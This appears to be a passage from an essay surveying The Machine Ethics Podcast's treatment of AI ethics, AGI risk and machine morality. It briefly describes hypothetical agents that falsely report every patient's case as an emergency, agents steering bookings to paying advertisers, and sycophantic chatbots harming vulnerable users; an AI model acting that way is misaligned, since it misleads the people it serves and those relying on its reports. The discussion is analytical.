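Wallach pointed to the field's record of bad predictions. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to launch the study of AI thought that machines would play chess like grandmasters and converse in ordinary language within a decade. Machines now do both, though it took far longer, so this history is better evidence that researchers get dates wrong than that AGI is impossible. Wallach also said, in June 2024, that many computer scientists were pushing back their AGI forecasts again as they came to understand the flaws of generative AI. Progress since then has been much faster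 than those revised forecasts would suggest.

His deeper doubt is about treating everything the mind does as computation. He thinks this is too simple, and after 50 years of meditation he believes there is more to consciousness than that. He may be right, but a machine could lack everything he finds special about the mind and still be better than people at running a company or breaking into a computer.

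Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist and former vice-president of research at Yahoo Labs, has asked why anyone would want to build AGI; the notes to Byford and Baeza-Yates (2022), *70. Rights, trust and ethical choice with Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, list "questioning people's intent to create AGI" as a topic. In Byford (2024), *91. What scares you about AI?*, a compilation of clips, he said he fears very good technical people who lack emotional intelligence. His example was a senior Google researcher who saw steps towards consciousness in language models, which Baeza-Yates said understand neither what they read nor what they write. The episode's summary misstates his fear as a worry about AI's lack of emotional intelligence.

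Wallach's main concern is who controls the technology. He told Byford that AI is in the hands of a "digital oligopoly" whose first obligation is to its shareholders. He said these companies know that some necessary regulations would hurt them, so they tell legislators the subject is too complicated and donate to their campaigns. He expects AI to serve small elites at everyone else's expense, mostly by replacing workers and enabling surveillance.

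This is a serious problem whether or not AGI ever arrives. It also makes loss of control more likely, because a company that answers mainly to shareholders has a reason to release a system before anyone knows it is safe, which is close to Miles's worry about competition. Outside testing and stronger regulators would help with both problems. But if governments let only a few licensed companies build the most powerful AI, inspectors would have fewer places to watch, while the oligopoly Wallach describes would become even stronger.

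Despite his scepticism, Wallach takes unlikely disasters seriously. He proposes "trade-off ethics", in which anyone choosing a course of action must weigh its possible harms and benefits, including improbable outcomes with a very large impact. By that standard, extinction deserves some attention even from people who think AGI is far off. Wallach has also discussed AGI governance on the Future of Life Institute's alignment podcast.

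He also told Byford that people might not get a grip on these technologies until there has been "some relatively major tragedy". Fischer similarly spoke of a "Fukushima moment", after the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan. Byford replied that governments still hadn't done enough after suicides and the chatbot Grok's sexual images of minors, and concluded that it would take something worse. Governments may learn to deal with Rudolph's catastrophes this way, because people can learn from a disaster if enough of them survive it. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so this would only work if smaller failures came first, as Shah expects them to.

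### What scares the other guests

Byford usually asks his guests what scares them about AI, and he has made two compilations of their answers. One of them, Byford (2021), *59. What scares you about AI?*, has nine guests and lasts under 17 minutes. It has no transcript, but the topics in its notes include surveillance, deepfakes, climate change, the lack of diversity in the field, human hubris and capitalism.

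None of the ten guests in the 2024 compilation mentioned human extinction. The futurist Roger Spitz came closest, mentioning nuclear bombs and the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists use to show how near they think the world is to destroying itself. Ryan Carrier, who works on auditing AI systems, was afraid of the power that some people hold, and doubted that anyone in the world fully complies with the EU's data protection law. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh feared that totalitarian governments would use AI. Others raised workers' rights, the climate crisis and copyright. Marie Oldfield said she wasn't scared, because she sees AI as a good challenge.

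Byford chose the guests and the clips, and each guest got less than a minute on average, so the clips can't be treated as a poll in which none of ten guests worries about extinction. Shah, Miles and Chace are in neither compilation, although all three had been on the show before the first one came out. According to the podcast's list of special editions, Byford did include Shah in a compilation about what excites guests about AI. The clips do show that people who work on AI ethics have other fears, many of them about things that are already happening.

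Cutting an answer short can also change how worried someone sounds. In Byford's clip, Wallach says he is less concerned about superintelligence than about people who overestimate AI and let it make critical decisions. The clip ends there, but in the full interview he immediately adds that those people are "totally naive" about the unlikely but very harmful things such systems could do.

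## How language models changed what the show means by safety

Language models first appear in the podcast's notes in May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, as a recent news item. The model was OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, which raised the question of what researchers should publish. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In August 2021, according to the Machine Ethics Podcast's episode list, Byford and Madhulika Srikumar discussed this staged release as an example of how to handle research that others could misuse (episode 60).

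By then, GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, had prompted a different worry. In March 2021, Byford and Damien Williams discussed whether people should fear losing their jobs to it, and why jobs matter culturally (episode 52). They also discussed "mothering AI", an idea the show returned to once chatbots were widely used.

In both episodes, the danger came from what people would do with a text generator. OpenAI could reduce that danger by withholding the model, at least until someone else built a similar one.

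### The yearly reviews

Around each New Year, Byford and a guest review the past year. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 reviews have transcripts, but for the earlier ones the table relies on the topics in the notes.

| Year | Guest | Language models | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ben Gilburt | GPT-3 | Not among the topics |
| 2021 | Merve Hickok | None among the topics | Not among the topics |
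| 2022 | Olivia Gambelin | ChatGPT's failures, truth in text models | Not among the topics |
| 2023 | Karin Rudolph | Regulation, copyright, search | Discussed at length |
| 2024 | Karin Rudolph | Agents, advertising, a possible plateau | A few remarks |
| 2025 | Lisa Talia Moretti | Low-quality content, Grok, harm to users | Not discussed |

ChatGPT came out two months before the 2022 review. According to AIhub's *The Machine Ethics Podcast* (2023), Byford and Gambelin, an AI ethicist, discussed when ChatGPT breaks down and what "truth" means for a model that generates text. They also discussed plagiarism by image generators, whether companies should pay artists for using their work in training sets, and the limits of AGI. These topics mostly concern whether the products work and who owns what goes into them.

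Byford and Rudolph's conversation was very different a year later, in the 2023 review. Byford said 2022 and 2023 had both been big years for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. He also called 2023 "the year of existential risk", because a subject that had been coming for a long time had finally reached the public.

### The letter, the resignation and the summit

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Rudolph placed Max Tegmark, the institute's president, among the longtermists and transhumanists, and thought Stuart Russell, another signatory, was much more moderate. She valued the letter's publicity more than its argument. She said academics had been discussing these risks among themselves, and suddenly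 everyone was on BBC News.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Byford suggested that people like Hinton felt the subject was too important to keep quiet about. Rudolph thought it a good sign that people were leaving to speak, but was less keen on the think tanks some of them might start, because these can turn into lobby groups. Neither discussed whether Hinton was right about the danger.

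The British government held its AI Safety Summit in November. Rudolph disagreed with cynics who called it a performance. She was pleased that China took part, and liked the idea of an international body, like the one for atomic energy, that could call a halt when a risk became too high. She called companies' offers of voluntary promises in place of regulation "complete nonsense". The summit was closed to most people, so she helped host a fringe event in Bristol, which Byford attended.

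Rudolph had the impression that the delegates had discussed long-term risks but not existential ones. That is doubtful, since one of the summit's round tables was about losing control of advanced AI. She was right that they also discussed bias and discrimination.

By the end of the year, Rudolph had noticed that "safety" was moving towards cybersecurity, which she didn't mind. She had also renamed her own AI ethics conference, adding first "risk" and then "safety", which had become too fashionable to leave out. One of the two, probably Byford, replied that AI ethics already includes risk and safety. The conference covered regulations, standards and training for businesses, so "safety" here was partly a new label for work that people in AI ethics already did.

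Extinction then came up less often in the reviews. In Byford and Rudolph (2024), *2024 in review with Karin Rudolph and Ben Byford*, it came up mainly when Rudolph complained that some people in the AI ethics world wanted nobody to talk about existential risk, while others dismissed every other problem. Byford thought the two groups were doing different work and had no reason to fight, though he suspected some of the bad feeling was about who got the funding. He said he cared about both. A year later, Byford and Moretti didn't mention extinction.

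Rudolph was the guest in both 2023 and 2024, so a change of guest doesn't explain the drop between those years. The most likely explanation is that a yearly review follows the news, and 2023 had a letter, a famous resignation and a summit to discuss. Byford's label therefore describes how much attention the risk got, and is little evidence of how large it was. Byford still discussed extinction on the show in the spring of 2026, with both Barrat and Fischer.

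### Agents and the plateau

Byford and Rudolph spent much of the 2024 review discussing agents, which are language models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Rudolph gave the example of an agent that books a hotel. She also described a Microsoft system in which an "orchestrator" directs several other agents.

She expected trouble when many people's agents try to get the same thing. Two agents, or two million, might compete for one hotel room. She took a more serious example from Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, in which patients send their agents to get hospital appointments and each agent insists that its user's case is an emergency.

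Suppose four patients want two appointments, and their true urgency on a scale from 1 to 10 is 9, 7, 4 and 2. If all the agents are honest, the hospital sees the first two patients. If every agent reports a 10, the hospital can only pick at random. There are six possible pairs, so the two sickest patients are both seen only one time in six.

Each of those agents does what its user wants, so each is aligned in the usual sense, but together they still produce a bad result. Rudolph added that people might pay for a pushier agent, which would favour the rich. Byford thought agents would need some sense of when not to push, which he called a problem for machine ethics. He wondered whether to leave this to the companies or pass laws. Rudolph said nobody had an answer yet.

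Advertising creates a different conflict. An agent might book a room with whichever hotel chain has paid its maker, which serves the maker at the user's expense. Defining alignment as doing what designers or users intend doesn't help here, because designers and users want different things.

Rudolph also asked how people would control agents once millions of them were dealing with one another. Byford imagined a badly programmed agent that kept calling itself until OpenAI's servers broke. This is a more ordinary loss of control than the one Miles and Barrat describe, and it doesn't require any single system to be smarter than people.

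Byford then asked what would happen if language models had gone as far as they could. Rudolph had heard many people say that the models had "hit a wall", but she didn't know if it was true. Even if it was, she expected researchers to look for more efficient methods and people to keep adopting existing models. Byford hoped for "a really hard plateau", because he was worried about the environmental impact and wanted companies to compete on reducing it.

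Neither of them predicted a plateau, and none came. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

Some of the progress since 2024 has come from "reasoning" models, which Byford described in Byford and Moretti (2026), *2025 wrap up with Lisa Talia Moretti & Ben Byford*, as producing an answer, checking it against the task and trying again. So people who expected smaller gains from simply adding data and computing power may have been partly right, but any who concluded that language models would stop improving were wrong. Their continued improvement matters for safety because a plateau would have given regulators and researchers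 time to catch up.

### From safety to safeguarding

Byford and Moretti, a digital sociologist, recorded their review on 9 January 2026, just after people on the social network X had been using its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs, including photographs of children, into sexual images. Moretti was appalled that anyone had approved such a feature. She said that it already broke the law, but that the law was not being enforced. Governments could simply block the service, as Italy had once blocked ChatGPT over data protection.

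Byford explained that the problem is hard to fix after training. A model that has learned from explicit material makes acceptable and unacceptable images in the same way, so its developers have to catch the unacceptable ones after the model generates them. This technical difficulty doesn't excuse X, because a company can still withdraw the feature while it looks for a better fix.

They also talked about people who had suffered psychosis after long conversations with chatbots. Moretti blamed companies for using human words such as "thinking" and "reasoning", which encourage people to believe that a chatbot understands and cares about them. She may be overstating the effect of the words. A chatbot that flatters a vulnerable person for hours could do harm whatever words its maker uses, and some of those people may have been ill already.

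Byford gets many messages from listeners who believe they have found a sentient being in a chatbot. He doesn't believe them, but he admitted that nobody has a test that would settle the question. He also gave a talk on "safety and safeguarding" (safeguarding is the British term for protecting children and vulnerable adults). He found it hard to tell schools to use a tool while warning pupils not to befriend it.

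Miles's main concern in 2021 was a future AGI, whereas the 2025 review is about what a working product does to the person using it. But Miles's specification problem also applies to chatbots. Byford said that training makes them very good at being pleasant to talk to, and Moretti said their answers are often sycophantic and not in the user's interest.

Moretti concluded that people should not trust these tools very much. That is good advice about treating a chatbot as a friend, but the FrontierMath scores show that it is a poor guide to what AI can do.

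### Rebecca Raper in 2020 and 2026

Rebecca Raper came on the show both before and after ChatGPT, so her episodes make a useful comparison. At the time of Byford and Raper (2020), *Moral Machines with Rebecca Raper*, she was a doctoral student at Oxford Brookes University, writing a thesis called "Autonomous Moral Artificial Intelligence". The episode's topics included why anyone should make moral machines, morals as constraints, and what gives a machine the capacity for morality.

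When Byford and Raper spoke again in May 2026, Raper was teaching robotics. She now thought the task was less about replicating human morality and more about "ensuring safety assurance", meaning some way to check that a system's decisions are safe. Byford said that chatbots are "more or less not safe", since they can hurt the people who use them, and Raper called this a pressing issue.

Raper objected to alignment because someone has to choose which human values to put into the machine, and the choice will favour some people over others. Byford replied that a model has values anyway, because its developers choose the training data and decide which answers to reward. Even without the rewards, it would pick up values from the data. Raper thought that was a separate problem of bias. Byford's argument is stronger, because if developers refuse to choose a model's values, the data will still determine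 them.

Raper also criticised guardrails, the controls that developers add to a finished model to block bad answers. She compared them to police, arguing that a more powerful system needs more police and that they will never catch everything. She wants people to govern how a system makes decisions from the start of its training.

Byford pressed her on how this would work. A website that recommends children's films has a narrow purpose, so its makers can decide what it should never suggest. But people can ask a general chatbot anything, and he didn't see how anyone could set rules for every question in advance. He called the idea "somewhat intractable". He also pointed out that a journalist or researcher sometimes needs an answer that would be wrong for the general public.

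Raper acknowledged that the idea needs work. Her example was age ratings on films, but a ratings board judges a film after it is made, which is closer to the guardrails she dislikes. The board also has to choose values to decide what is bad for children. A better example might be leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model that wasn't trained on instructions for a weapon needs fewer guardrails to stop it from repeating them, although a very capable model might work some of them out.

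Raper worries about robots because she sees engineers put ready-made AI systems in them without knowing those systems' risks. A robot told to throw away all the red boxes might bin a treasured toy that looks like one, while a chatbot that made the same mistake would only give a wrong answer. Factories have used robot arms for decades and take physical safety seriously, but Raper thinks many people in the industry are naive about AI.

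She also said that AI ethics "has almost been pushed aside for economic purposes". Byford agreed, and said he had thought of writing an article called something like "AI ethics is dead and capitalism killed it". Eight months earlier, he had given a different explanation, complaining that alignment was taking up "all the oxygen in the room". If money is the cause, companies neglect ethics because it slows them down, and alignment researchers who want companies to slow down would have the same complaint. Neither Byford nor Raper offered figures, so their claim that ethics has been sidelined is an impression, though both work in the field.

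### Raising a moral machine

Raper gave up on replicating human morality as the show was returning to moral machines. The Machine Ethics Podcast's playlist on machine ethics has no episodes between her first, in August 2020, and Wallach's, in July 2024. It then has five episodes in two years. During the gap, Byford and the ethicist Reid Blackman discussed machine ethics as a fool's errand, according to the notes to a July 2022 episode.

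Oliver Bridge thinks it is worth trying to foster morality in machines. Byford recorded *Fostering morality with Dr Oliver Bridge* (Byford and Bridge, 2025) on 19 September 2025, after a three-day conference on superintelligence at the University of Exeter, where Bridge lectures in education. Bridge said there was a very good chance that people won't be able to control powerful machines, in which case we will have to rely on their morality overlapping with ours.

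Bridge said most attempts at machine morality start from a rule to obey or a result to maximise, because those are easy to turn into training. He prefers virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle that asks what a good person is like. A compassionate person doesn't calculate before helping someone. Bridge wants a machine that behaves well in the same way, because of how its makers built it.

He takes three ideas from Aristotle: an end to aim for, the function something serves in reaching it, and the excellences it needs to perform that function well. Honesty is an excellence because people who can trust one another don't waste effort second-guessing what they hear. Someone with practical wisdom, which comes from experience, knows when a white lie would be better.

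Bridge thinks that in people, much of this comes from socialisation. A school that teaches eight hours of maths a week and two of art shows children that it values maths more, even if no teacher says so. He sees the same pattern in animals, citing a comparison of 15 primate species in which those that help raise one another's young were also more willing to share food.

He applies this to machines by arguing that a thing is good if it serves the larger system it belongs to. A knife for tomatoes should be sharp, but someone who has to use it as a hammer would want it to be heavy. A machine would therefore have to work out which systems it is part of and what those systems need before acting.

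Bridge's example is the recommendation algorithm of a social network. Its owners treat it as part of a company, so it is optimized for attention, and an anxious teenager who looks at distressing posts gets more of them. Bridge blames this for a rise in suicide among girls, though researchers disagree about how much social media contributed. If the designers counted the user as part of the system, the user's distress would be a reason to stop showing those posts. He thinks today's language models can already detect when a user is unhappy, so a well-designed one wouldn't need a special rule against showing depressing posts to depressed people.

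Bridge explains how children become good and describes what a good machine would do, but the main gap in his account is that he gives no training method to connect the two. He says that emotions drive moral behaviour and that machines don't have them. When Byford asked how child development might apply to AI, Bridge answered that human and machine learning are entirely different, and that he couldn't consciously apply one to the other.

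His definition of "good" also has a problem. A careful clerk may serve a cruel government very well, but that doesn't make the work right. Bridge could reply that the government harms the larger system it belongs to, humanity. But then what counts as good depends on the purpose of the largest system, which he says is mostly to keep existing. That could justify sacrificing a few people whenever it helps the whole to survive.

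Byford found the ideas useful but kept asking how to apply them. He pointed out that the Greeks had their own society in mind 2,000 years ago, and asked how anyone would define "better" for a machine. He also asked how it would work for users from different cultures and levels of wealth. Bridge said this was "the main question" and that he would need to think hard about it. For the social network, Byford suggested aiming for users' wellness instead of their attention, though he admitted this would be hard. It would also bring back the measurement problem, since wellness is no easier to score than happiness.

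Bridge isn't frightened, because he trusts that people will "hit on the brakes" before things get rough. This trust is in tension with his reason for wanting moral machines, because if people can't control the machines, they may not be able to stop them.

Two months later, Byford and Jen Semler, a philosopher at Cornell Tech in New York, discussed what a machine would need to be a moral agent. Semler said it must be able to act for reasons, which involves something like beliefs and desires. It must notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh those considerations and decide. It must also be the kind of thing that can have obligations and be responsible for what it does. She thinks no existing AI system is close.

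Bridge's algorithm would meet only part of this standard. It would detect that a user is depressed, but it might withhold distressing posts only because training rewarded it for doing so. Semler would see this as acting in line with what is right, but not for that reason.

She is more helpful to Bridge on feelings, because she argues that a moral agent needn't be conscious. She says a "philosophical zombie", a being that works just as a person does but has no inner experience, would still be a moral agent. If she is right, a machine could lack feelings and still be moral, though it would need something that plays the role emotions play in people.

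Semler said the only way she knows to make a moral agent is to have and raise a human child. She then asked why anyone would spend that effort on a machine instead. Byford answered that you could copy the machine.

She argues for trying because most decisions involve values, so a machine that acts without supervision will have to make moral decisions. She doubts that guardrails or further training can make chatbots fully safe if they can't reason morally. That leaves companies to either release them anyway and accept the harm, or restrict them and make them less useful. For now, she would leave moral decisions to people. Her example was bail, where a defendant deserves a judge who recognises them as a person, even if software could predict reoffending without bias.

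Moral agency wouldn't guarantee safety either. People are moral agents and do terrible things, and Semler herself said that ethicists seem to behave no better than anyone else. A company that built a true moral agent would still have to test the agent's behavior, so Raper's assurance would be necessary even if Bridge succeeded.

At the end of Raper's second episode, Byford suggested working out what today's AI does well, using it there, and adding stronger controls elsewhere. This is practical, but someone would have to keep checking what AI does well. A list of AI's weaknesses from July 2025 would have included the hardest FrontierMath problems and would have been out of date 14 months later.
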